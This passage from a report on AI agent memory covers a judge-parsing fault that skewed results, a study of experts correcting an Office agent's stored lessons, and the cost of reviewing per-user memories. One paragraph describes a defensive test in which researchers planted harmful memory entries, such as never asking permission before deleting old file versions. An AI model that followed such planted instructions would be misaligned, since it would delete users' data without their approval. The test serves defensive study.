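| Labelled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Brackets | 21% | 28% | 52% |

An LLM judge scored the results, and a fault in the software that read its replies distorted an early version of the experiment. When a stored memory contained two expressions of doubt, or hedges, the judge often listed both in a format that the software couldn't read. The software counted these replies as lost hedges, although they were the clearest cases of hedges surviving. In the affected runs, the fault more than doubled the apparent advantage of the labelled fields, from 4.0 to 9.3 points. Anyone who uses a judge should keep its raw replies and count unreadable ones separately.

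### Human review and its cost

People can also check entries directly. *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate Microsoft Office and store lessons from earlier attempts. Experts corrected or removed bad lessons, and the developers then froze the memory so the agent could not change it. With OpenAI's model, the success rate on 36 PowerPoint tasks was 25% without memory, 47% with uncorrected memory and about 52% after the corrections. The corrections added only roughly two successful tasks, so most of the gain came from having a memory.

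Review was more clearly useful against deliberate attacks. The researchers tried to plant 60 harmful instructions, such as never asking permission before deleting old file versions. Automatic filters stopped 47, and the reviewers found and removed the other 13.

Experienced reviewers needed about 60 minutes to review 50 entries in a spreadsheet. They needed about 7 minutes with a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases and let them accept or edit an entry with one click. Nguyen and colleagues measured the time saved but not whether reviewers missed more errors with the tool, which they might if they looked mainly at the highlighted phrases.

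Entries about a user would probably take longer to review. An Office expert can often judge a rule about PowerPoint from experience, but a reviewer of Priya's memories would have to find the right passage in her conversations. Even at 8.4 seconds each, the roughly 3,600 entries that MemOS extracted per user on HaluMem-Medium would take more than eight hours. Reviewing only the entries FactWash flags would take about two and a half hours per user if it flagged 29% of them, as it did with the entries from the Enron emails. But the reviewer would not see invented entries that FactWash did not flag.
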